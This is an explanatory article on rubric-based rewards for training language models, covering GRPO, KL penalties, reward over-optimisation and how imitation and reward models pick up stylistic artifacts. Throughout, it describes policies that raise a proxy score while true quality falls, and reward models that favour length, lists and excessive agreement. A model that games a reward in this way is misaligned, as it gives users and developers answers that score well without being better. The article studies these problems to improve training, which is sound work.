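# Rubric-based rewards: learning from stronger models' answers without copying their style

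## How does training with a rubric reward work?

Rubric-based rewards are a way to train large language models on tasks that have no single right answer to check, such as giving medical advice or explaining a field of research. For each training prompt, a person or another model writes a rubric, a list of explicit criteria with weights. The model in training answers the prompt, and a second model grades the answer on each criterion. The reward, the number that training tries to raise, is the weighted share of criteria met. The term comes from education, where a rubric turns a teacher's impression of quality into standards that another marker can apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it in much the same way for language models, with criteria that are written in plain language and that a grader can check independently of one another.

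Developers use rubric rewards in post-training. By this stage, the model has already learned language and facts from a large body of text, and developers are shaping how it answers.

### Rewarding a model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. A *rollout* is one answer sampled from the current policy. The training algorithm uses the rollouts' rewards to adjust the model's parameters, making high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely.

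Unchecked, this can carry the policy far from the model it started as and damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Most set-ups therefore subtract a penalty for distance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, state the goal in its usual form:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is computed by sampling answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If every answer the policy gives is ten times as probable as it was under the starting model, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model.

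Training data is *on-policy* when the current policy produced it and *off-policy* when it came from anything else, such as a stronger model, a person or a rewriting procedure. Imitation usually uses off-policy data. Its standard form is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the policy assigns to each successive token (a word or a fragment of one) of a finished answer. When training uses a reward instead, the policy writes the answer itself and only the score comes from outside.

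Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from an AI company, compares imitation and reinforcement learning to two ways of learning chess. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice will rarely reach. If a student model makes an early mistake that its teacher never makes, it has no example of how to recover, and on long answers the errors compound. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach. The player learns from their own moves but gets only one result per game, which does not show which move decided it.

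Sampling from the current model during training can measurably improve results. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two runs that fine-tuned a small model on correct solutions to mathematics problems. One run used solutions from the initial model, and the other, the on-policy run, used solutions from the model as it changed. The two performed about equally early on, but the on-policy run later did clearly better. This fits the explanation that the initial model's solutions resemble the current model's less and less as training goes on.

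Rubric training can use *exemplars*, which are strong answers from another source, to guide whoever writes the rubric. Training still reinforces only the policy's own answers.

### From criteria to a reward

The reward for an answer is

r = (Σ wᵢVᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and Vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The model that makes these yes-or-no decisions is the *verifier*; the model that writes or revises the rubric is the *proposer*. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as proposer and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini as verifier, since the verifier has to grade every rollout. For a prompt that asks for a likely diagnosis, they suggest heavy weights for naming the correct condition and for recognising an emergency, and a light one for mentioning the typical treatment.

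Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. This matters because rubrics vary in length. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated rubrics with 7 to 20 criteria for medicine and science. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Faults to avoid had a weight of 0.9 and were worded positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that a yes always adds to the score. They also point out that a rubric with the single criterion "the final answer matches the known answer" reproduces reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an older method that works well in mathematics and programming.

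Besides the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues tried having a judge model read the whole rubric and give one overall mark from 1 to 10. This gave the strongest results in their comparison, but it is harder to inspect than a weighted sum because it doesn't show which criteria determined the mark. Zhang and colleagues used the weighted sum because it is simple, though they conceded that it is probably not the best way to combine criteria.

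### What the policy learns from a group of rollouts

A reward of 0.67 means little by itself, because some prompts are easy and some rubrics lenient. The training algorithm needs a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, takes the baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward; GRPO does without it. The steps are these:

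1. Sample a group of rollouts for one prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*).
2. Compute the reward of each.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
4. Raise the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it in rollouts with a negative one, within a limit on the size of each update and with the KL penalty applied.

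In an invented example, a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe. The rubric has three criteria: the answer warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 3), suggests a safer painkiller (weight 2), and lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care (weight 1). The policy writes four answers.

| Rollout | Warns of bleeding (3) | Safer painkiller (2) | Urgent signs (1) | Reward | Advantage |
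|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.186. Answer C meets criteria worth two thirds of the total weight, yet the update makes it less probable because the other answers did better on average. If D had left out the warning, its reward would have been 0 and C's advantage would have been +0.11, even with C unchanged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as entirely about an answer's value relative to its peers.

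Deleting the first criterion, which carries half the total weight and which all four answers meet, changes the rewards to 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 but leaves the advantages unchanged. If the criterion stays but all four answers fail it, the rewards are 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0, and the advantages are again the same. A criterion with the same verdict for every answer adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it. Its weight also adds to the denominator, which shrinks all the differences by a common factor, but dividing by the standard deviation undoes this. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Rubric Dropout* that any normalising factor shared by the whole group cancels.

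The policy learns from a criterion only when some rollouts in the group meet it and others don't. On a given prompt, it can therefore learn nothing from a criterion that is correct, important and heavily weighted. That criterion may have mattered earlier, when some rollouts still failed it, and it may matter again if the policy starts failing it.

When every rollout for a prompt receives the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This is common. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B in alternating phases as policy and as rubric writer, and checked 100 fixed prompts during training. Between 27% and 32% of the groups of rollouts had identical rewards at the checks up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. The rollouts in such a group may be near copies of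 one another, in which case no rubric could rank them usefully, or they may differ in ways the rubric doesn't capture, which only a better rubric can fix.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with a method that learns from pairs of answers instead of groups. They kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion.

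### When the score and the quality part company

A rubric score is a *proxy reward*, used in place of true quality because nobody can measure quality directly at every training step. Any proxy has errors. *Over-optimisation* occurs when further training keeps raising the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

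The classic study of how far a policy can safely be optimised against a reward model is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). It used an older kind of reward, the *Bradley-Terry reward model*, which is a network trained on pairs of answers to give the preferred one a higher score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and kept scoring its answers with the large model.

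At first both scores rose. Then the true score peaked and declined while the proxy score kept climbing. The curves were regular enough to fit with short formulas. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, the true score follows

R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty above. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to where it started by d = α/β. For reinforcement learning the fit is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more labelled pairs improved the true score. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective didn't improve it, but stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their settings.

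Well-behaved random noise in the proxy would not explain why true quality falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equalled true quality plus such noise, picking answers with high proxy scores would still raise true quality slowly, though by less than the increase in proxy score. Gao and colleagues make this argument formally, and conclude from the observed decline that the proxy's errors must be of another kind. Either the noise is less regular, or the proxy systematically misjudges the answers that result from heavy optimisation, for instance because it overrates a feature that the policy can easily produce.

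Adding preference data increases the achievable true reward only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Under this law, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The derivation uses a simplified model in which true rewards follow a bell curve, but the law also closely fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model provided the true reward.

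Yang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with rubric rewards when they graded the trained models with a *reference judge*, a stronger model that was not used in training.

### Where rubric rewards came from

Training against written standards became prominent with *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote roughly ten plain-language principles to make an assistant less harmful. A model used a principle to choose the better of two answers. These choices trained a preference model, which supplied the reward. The principles were the same for every prompt and affected the policy only through the preference model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, place Rule Based Rewards after *Constitutional AI*. This 2024 method used written rules directly as rewards, mainly for safety. Criteria for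 each individual prompt came in July 2025, with the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues and the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. When Gunjal and colleagues applied one generic list to all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", the trained model did worse than with prompt-specific rubrics, because a generic list misses what a particular question requires.

Writing prompt-specific criteria requires knowing what a good answer to that prompt contains, and strong exemplars are an obvious source. But an exemplar also has *artifacts*, features that reflect its author and not its quality, such as its length, layout, stock phrases, and the solution path its author happened to take. Zhang and colleagues maintain that rubrics can use such answers "while remaining insensitive to their artifacts". In the warfarin example, the criterion about urgent signs of bleeding might have come from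 a stronger model's answer, and the policy could meet it in one plain sentence, whatever headings and bullet points the original used. Whether rubrics can generally keep what is good in an exemplar and drop the rest is an empirical question.

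## Why use answers better than the model can write?

A developer could avoid the artifacts that exemplars bring by writing rubrics from the policy's own answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that such rubrics would be weakest where accuracy matters most. Training concentrates the policy on the answers that score highest, so errors in ranking the best answers do the most damage. The untrained policy rarely writes such answers, so examples have to come from another source. A theorem supports the claim about errors, and the need for outside examples is an inference from it.

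### How training concentrates on high scores

The usual training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. This requires the quantity reward − β × log(trained probability / starting probability) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

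Suppose one answer scores 0.2 higher than another. With 1/β = 5, training multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7. With 1/β = 50, a weaker penalty, it multiplies them by about 22,000. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.01 in their runs, so 1/β was 100. The comparison is loose, because GRPO rescales rewards and practical training stops short of the exact solution.

To describe errors in the proxy reward, they introduce a function f that converts true reward into proxy reward. A correct proxy has f(r) = r. Let R be the true reward of an answer sampled from the starting policy. Their Proposition 1 gives the average true reward after training on a prompt:

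E[R × exp(f(R)/β)] / E[exp(f(R)/β)]

This is a weighted average of true reward in which the proxy sets the weights.

Theorem 1 adds two assumptions. The true reward R is uniform between 0 and 1, so an answer with a true reward of 0.9 beats 90% of the starting policy's answers, and the average true reward equals the win rate against the starting policy. The proxy reward f(R) is also uniform, so the proxy may put answers in the wrong order but spreads its scores in the same way. Under these assumptions:

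- KL divergence = [(1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1] / (e^(1/β) − 1) − log β − log(e^(1/β) − 1)
- average true reward = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of an answer whose proxy score is u. The KL formula does not contain f, so at a given β an accurate proxy and an inaccurate one move the policy the same KL distance from its starting point. Any difference in true reward comes only from how the proxies order the answers. In the formula for true reward, the weight e^(u/β) grows exponentially with the proxy score.

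### The theorem in numbers

Zhang and colleagues test proxies that reverse the order of answers within one part of the range. Reversing the best half, for example, gives the best answer a score of 0.5 and a median answer a score of 1. The table shows the theorem's results for several such proxies. Before training, the average true reward is 0.5.

| Proxy | 1/β = 5 (KL 0.65) | 1/β = 50 (KL 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
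| Correct | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Worst half reversed | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Best half reversed | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Worst 90% reversed | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Best 10% reversed | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n−1)/n, a bound that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reviews, so the two columns correspond roughly to picking the best of 4 answers and the best of 50.

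Reversing the best half lowers the true reward far more than reversing the worst half. The loss is larger by a factor of exactly e^(1/2β), which is about 12 in the left column and about 70 billion in the right. With the best half reversed, the true reward rises to a peak of 0.63 when 1/β is about 4.6, then falls back towards 0.5 as the policy concentrates on median answers, which the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in their experiments.

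Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation arises mainly from errors in how the proxy reward scores the best answers, and that ranking those answers correctly is enough to guide training well. They calculate that a proxy that correctly identifies and orders the best 40% of answers is near-optimal, however it scores the rest.

How much a proxy's accuracy on the best answers matters depends on how strongly training optimises. A proxy that is accurate only on the best 10% of answers leads to 0.97 under strong optimisation. Under weak optimisation, it leaves the policy slightly worse than before training, because most of the probability still lies on ordinary answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the related point that a small change can concentrate probability on a flaw already common in the starting policy's answers, so the harm does not depend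 only on how far the policy moves.

The size of the misranked region also matters. Reversing the ranking of the entire best 10% still leaves an average of 0.92, because every answer in that region is better than 90% of what the policy used to write. Confusing excellent answers with very good ones therefore limits the gain from training, but the collapse to 0.52 happens only when excellent answers are confused with median ones.

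### Why the examples come from elsewhere

With a correct proxy and 1/β = 50, the trained policy's average answer is as good as the top 2% of the starting policy's answers. The rubric writer needs to see answers that good, preferably two of them, to work out how they differ. Sixteen samples from the starting policy have about a 28% chance of including at least one top-2% answer and about a 4% chance of including at least two, and someone would still have to recognise them. Zhang and colleagues call sampling this way extremely inefficient and instead use stronger models and rewriting, which produce high-quality answers directly.

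This step works only if the distinctions revealed by a stronger model's answers also apply to the best answers the policy can write, which the theorem does not show. The tail in the theorem consists of the starting policy's own best answers, because R is the reward of an answer which that policy wrote. An exemplar from a much stronger model may be an answer that the policy would almost never produce, so how the reward scores it hardly matters to training. A criterion such as "says which test would confirm the diagnosis" could well apply to the policy's answers too. Zhang and colleagues had to measure separately whether rubrics from strong exemplars rank good answers more accurately.

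### A reward that favours a style

The theorem assumes that the proxy score depends only on an answer's true quality, so two equally good answers get the same score even if one is in plain paragraphs and the other has bold headings. A reward that favours length or layout violates this assumption, and exemplars full of artifacts might produce such a reward. The theorem therefore gives a reason to care about the tail, but no evidence that rubrics resist artifacts. Zhang and colleagues base that claim on the way a rubric restricts the reward to aspects of the answer that bear on its quality.

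A more general result can represent a preference for style. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the exact solution changes the average true reward by

Cov(true reward, exp(proxy/β) / E[exp(proxy/β)])

where the covariance and the expectation run over the starting policy's answers. The formula makes no assumption about how rewards are distributed, and the proxy's error may depend on anything in the answer.

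In an invented example, a tenth of the starting policy's answers have bold headings, which are unrelated to quality, and the proxy adds 0.2 to the score of any answer that has them. With 1/β = 50, the share of answers with headings rises from 10% to 99.96%. Average quality still reaches 0.98, but the KL divergence rises from 2.9 to 5.2, so the policy moves much further from its starting point without any extra benefit. Capping the divergence at 2.9 would therefore have lowered quality. If the answers with headings were also worse on average, the bonus itself could reduce quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage depends on the exponential of the error divided by β, so weakening the penalty magnifies even a modest bias.

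*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) treats true quality as a function of the proxy's ranking, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' approach. Equally good answers can then have different proxy scores. Theorem 1's formula for true reward still holds in this wider setting if f⁻¹(u) is replaced by the average true quality of all answers with proxy score u. The exponential weight still emphasizes the tail, but the tail now consists of the answers that the proxy scores highest, whether or not they are good.

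Ranking the best answers correctly is enough only if the reward also keeps bad answers out of the top scores. Zhang and colleagues reverse the order of the worst answers only among themselves, so a bad answer never gets a top score. If the proxy instead swaps the best and worst tenths of answers, the average true reward is 0.45 with 1/β = 5 and 0.09 with 1/β = 50.

Khalaf and colleagues tested errors at the top of the proxy's ranking with 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n grew, best-of-n sampling first increased the true reward and then reduced it. Even when only the top 5% of answers were reversed, a softer selection rule, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from n ≈ 50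 onwards.

### How much rests on uniform rewards?

Zhang and colleagues defend the uniformity assumption by saying that it matches earlier analyses of best-of-n sampling and makes average reward equal to win rate. For true reward, the assumption does little harm, because replacing each answer's quality with its percentile among the starting policy's answers makes any continuous distribution uniform and leaves the win rate unchanged. But percentiles don't show how much better one answer is than another. The difference between the 98th and 99th percentiles might be trivial on one prompt and life-saving on another.

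Assuming that the proxy is uniform has larger consequences. Khalaf and colleagues also assume this, which is harmless for best-of-n because only the order of the scores matters. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weights answers by an exponential function of their scores, so the gaps between scores matter too, and converting scores to percentiles changes the trained policy.

Rubric scores are also far from uniform. A rubric with three criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1 can produce only seven different scores, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that excellent and merely great answers easily tie. If the best tenth of answers all tie for the top score, the policy's average approaches 0.95 instead of 1 as the penalty weakens. Ranking those same answers in reverse order would cause a larger loss.

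How far to trust scores depends on how many answers score near the maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) models the chance that a score lies within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). With κ = 1, scores are uniform and 1% of answers lie within 0.01 of the maximum, while with κ = 4, about 32% do. The paper's analysis favours picking the highest-scoring answer when top scores are rare, and a more cautious choice when they are common. It covers selection among finished answers, not training, but the case where top scores are common resembles a rubric that most of the policy's answers nearly satisfy.

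Normalised rubric scores avoid one severe failure of proxy rewards because they cannot exceed 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments in which true reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty when the proxy had heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure. A rubric score can still be misleading, since every proxy in the table above is bounded too.

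### Other accounts of where errors do harm

Some theories judge a proxy by its average error instead of its error in the tail. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any method of choosing answers with an imperfect proxy, there are cases in which the loss of true reward is at least ¼√(Cε²). Here ε² is the proxy's squared error averaged over the starting policy's answers, and C measures how poorly that policy covers the answers one wants. If the target is a random answer from the best 1%, C is 100, so with an average squared error of 0.01 the loss can be at least 0.25.

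This bound is compatible with the emphasis on the tail, because proxies with the same average error can have different errors in the tail. A proxy with an average squared error of 0.01 could be off by 0.1 on every answer, or off by 1 on the best 1% of answers and exact on the rest. The second proxy would be far worse for strong optimisation.

A more serious challenge is that the exact solution describes where training would end with unlimited effort, but each actual update depends on what the policy currently writes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested one summarisation task and one safety task, and found that GRPO gained substantially less reward than the theoretical limit at every KL divergence they tested, while best-of-n came close to the limit.

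*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses training updates in a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. In this model, an answer's influence on an update is proportional to its current probability. Reward errors on initially improbable answers therefore make little difference, but the longer training runs, the more improbable an answer must be at the start for this to hold.

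Some errors in a proxy reward provably help training. In one demonstration, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more probable answer had 0.8, and all others had −1. Training on the true reward drew the policy to the mediocre answer, where it stalled. When the proxy wrongly gave that answer −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The error avoided a longer delay when the best answer had a lower starting probability.

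A rubric scored as a weighted sum gives partial credit, which can affect what a model learns. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that imposed two constraints, such as beginning the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some uneven cases, however, the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed to do so with the all-or-nothing reward.

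A reward can also be too demanding. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward trains a policy slowly if it gives that policy's answers nearly equal scores. A rubric whose criteria only distinguish between excellent answers could cause this problem early in training, when the policy's answers all fail every criterion and get the same score.

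## What does a model pick up when it learns from those answers directly?

A developer can use a stronger model's answers without a rubric. The simplest option is to fine-tune the policy on them. Another is to have a judge compare the answers in pairs and train a Bradley-Terry reward model on its choices. Both methods are older than rubric rewards, and both can teach a model the answers' artifacts along with their quality.

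### Why imitation copies everything

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the *next-token loss*:

loss = −Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here P is the probability that the student, the model in training, gives to each token of the exemplar. The sum doesn't weight tokens by importance, so a heading, a stock phrase and the name of a drug all count in the same way. The least probable tokens contribute most to the sum.

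Suppose an exemplar for the warfarin question opens with a bold heading and later uses the word "bleeding". If the student gave the heading a probability of 0.02 and "bleeding" a probability of 0.6, the losses are 3.9 and 0.5. The heading contributes nearly eight times as much loss as the key word of the warning, even though the teacher could have left the heading out without harm. Training on many exemplars averages out the teacher's one-off choices but not its habits. If 80% of the teacher's answers have headings, the loss is lowest when 80% of the student's answers have them too.

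Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned early open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, gathered mostly from public websites. They then measured how closely the fine-tuned models' answers resembled ChatGPT's, using the similarity between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt as a rough upper limit.

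| Similarity to ChatGPT | Before imitation | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The student models did not gain factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of such knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%. But both people and models can miss errors in a confident, well-organised answer. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

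Imitation also worked in some of the same experiments. When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its accuracy rose to 22%. A 13-billion-parameter model went from 20% to 27%, not far below ChatGPT's 31%. Imitation can teach content when the training answers include many examples of it. Copying ChatGPT's manner also had some value, because the students learned to decline questionable requests and wrote less toxic text.

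### How long a teacher's habits last

Student models copy their teachers' grammar as well as their layout. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's answers. Overlap in wording was unreliable, but sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner–adjective–noun, worked better because students tended to use the same sequences as their teachers.

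These habits can survive later reinforcement learning. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, built a profile of each candidate teacher from sequences of three to five parts of speech. They dropped the patterns that all candidates used about equally, then looked for the candidate that a student was unusually close to. Their test cases included twelve public models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Ten of the twelve had since gone through reward-based or self-play training without any new R1 answers. The method picked R1 out of ten candidates for all twelve models, on two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversation prompts. It did not pick R1 for the two original models that the students were made from.

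A plausible reason for this persistence is that a reward for correct answers does not push a model to change its sentence structure. However, Jang and colleagues found that further supervised fine-tuning could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify, and that the method often failed to identify the exact teacher when the candidates included closely related models. A grammatical fingerprint is harmless in itself, but it is evidence that a developer cannot count on later reinforcement learning to remove what a model picked up through imitation.

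### When a teacher's style costs ability

Copying style can make a student model worse when it already has a settled way of reasoning. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, gave to 80,000 programming questions. The student's scores fell on two programming benchmarks, from 18.75% to 8.73% on OJBench and from 55.1% to 41.3% on a version of LiveCodeBench.

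To test whether style was to blame, they split the loss into two sums, one over *capability tokens*, such as code and numbers, and one over *style tokens*, such as "wait" and "okay, let's see". They then had the two models write the training answers together:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, starting with an opening phrase.
2. A small trained classifier finds where the stylistic wording ends and cuts the text there.
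3. The teacher continues with the substance, and a second classifier cuts its text where it turns to stylistic wording.
4. The models alternate until the reasoning is complete, and the student writes the final answer.

In these mixed answers, the student supplied the connecting phrases, but the teacher still wrote up to 78% of the tokens. Fine-tuning on them raised the student's OJBench score to 25.43% and its LiveCodeBench score to 62.9%, so most of the teacher's text became useful with this change.

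Style is probably only part of the explanation. In another condition, the student wrote the whole answer itself after seeing the teacher's reference answer, and its OJBench score still fell, to 14.22%. The mixed answers were also shorter than the teacher's own, apparently because the student's tendency towards shorter reasoning led the teacher to finish earlier. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the mixed answers solved more problems than the teacher did alone.

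The damage also depends on the student, and for a weak starting model the quality of the exemplars can far outweigh their artifacts. Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not gone through the same post-training, improved when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the teacher's unaltered text, and on OJBench the mixed answers were only 0.43 points better. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned their policy, the same base model, on answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two answers for each of 5,000 medical prompts. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting answers with those of Qwen3-8B, and the *win rate*, the share of comparisons won, rose from 10.8% to 25.8%. The score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by experts, rose from 0.17 to about 0.30.

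### What a reward model learns from pairs

Training a reward model on exemplars avoids copying their text, since the policy still writes its own answers. The artifacts can now enter through the score. A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a reward r and predicts that a judge will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the rewards to make the judge's choices as probable as possible, so any feature that helps predict those choices can affect the reward, whether or not it is a reason for them. If length is the only feature and the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs, the best fit gives the longer answer a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When a policy trains on this reward with 1/β = 10, the exact solution multiplies the odds in favour of the longer answer by about 58, so a mild tendency in the data becomes a strong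 one in the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that, in practice, longer answers are over-represented among preferred ones and training on the resulting rewards greatly amplifies the skew.

Length is the best-known source of bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also includes paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) covers lists, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. It tests each feature by rewriting an answer to strengthen only that feature, then comparing the reward model's preference with people's.

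Attempts to remove a bias can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested whether five reward models preferred right answers to wrong ones on school mathematics problems. Each right answer came in a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a padded version, averaging 477. An older reward model did no better than chance when the right answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, did worse when the right answer was padded.

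Fein and colleagues also found that reward models score answers higher or lower depending on which language model's style they resemble. For 4,800 answers, they measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but every reward model had some with magnitudes of 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers could reduce the length bias by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of an answer, but they consider the sensitivity to style too entangled with content to fix this simply.

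Pairs of exemplars cause a further problem because the formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so whatever both answers share cancels out. If both of a strong model's answers name the correct diagnosis, the pair carries no information about how much to penalize a wrong one. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to distinguish between polished answers, but during reinforcement learning it must grade a weaker policy's answers, which may differ mainly in whether the diagnosis is right.

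*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides related evidence that a mismatch between reward model and policy hurts. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided they matched the policy. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different base model or had learned from different prompts than those used to train the policy. Because these mismatches involve base models and prompts, they support the point about exemplars only by analogy.

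### The health experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested exemplar pairs directly. For each of their medical training prompts, they sampled two answers from the untrained policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and two from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair. They trained reward models on these choices, starting from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used each reward model to train the policy with GRPO.

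| Pairs used to train the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy (the policy's own answers) | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Off-policy (Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers) | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Replacing the policy's own answers with better ones lowered both the win rate and the HealthBench score. This would be expected if the reward model had learned distinctions that rarely arise among the policy's answers. Using both kinds of pairs raised the win rate by 3.9 points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues think the reward model learned superficial features from the exemplars that an AI judge favors, without any gain in medical ability as measured by HealthBench, the more objective benchmark.

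That reading is reasonable but indirect, because it is based on the gap between the two measures rather than a count of words or headings in the trained policy's answers. The win rate also uses different questions from HealthBench, 1,000 held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, so the policy may have improved on those in ways that HealthBench doesn't test. The combined reward model also had twice as many examples of preferences from GPT-4.1, the final judge.

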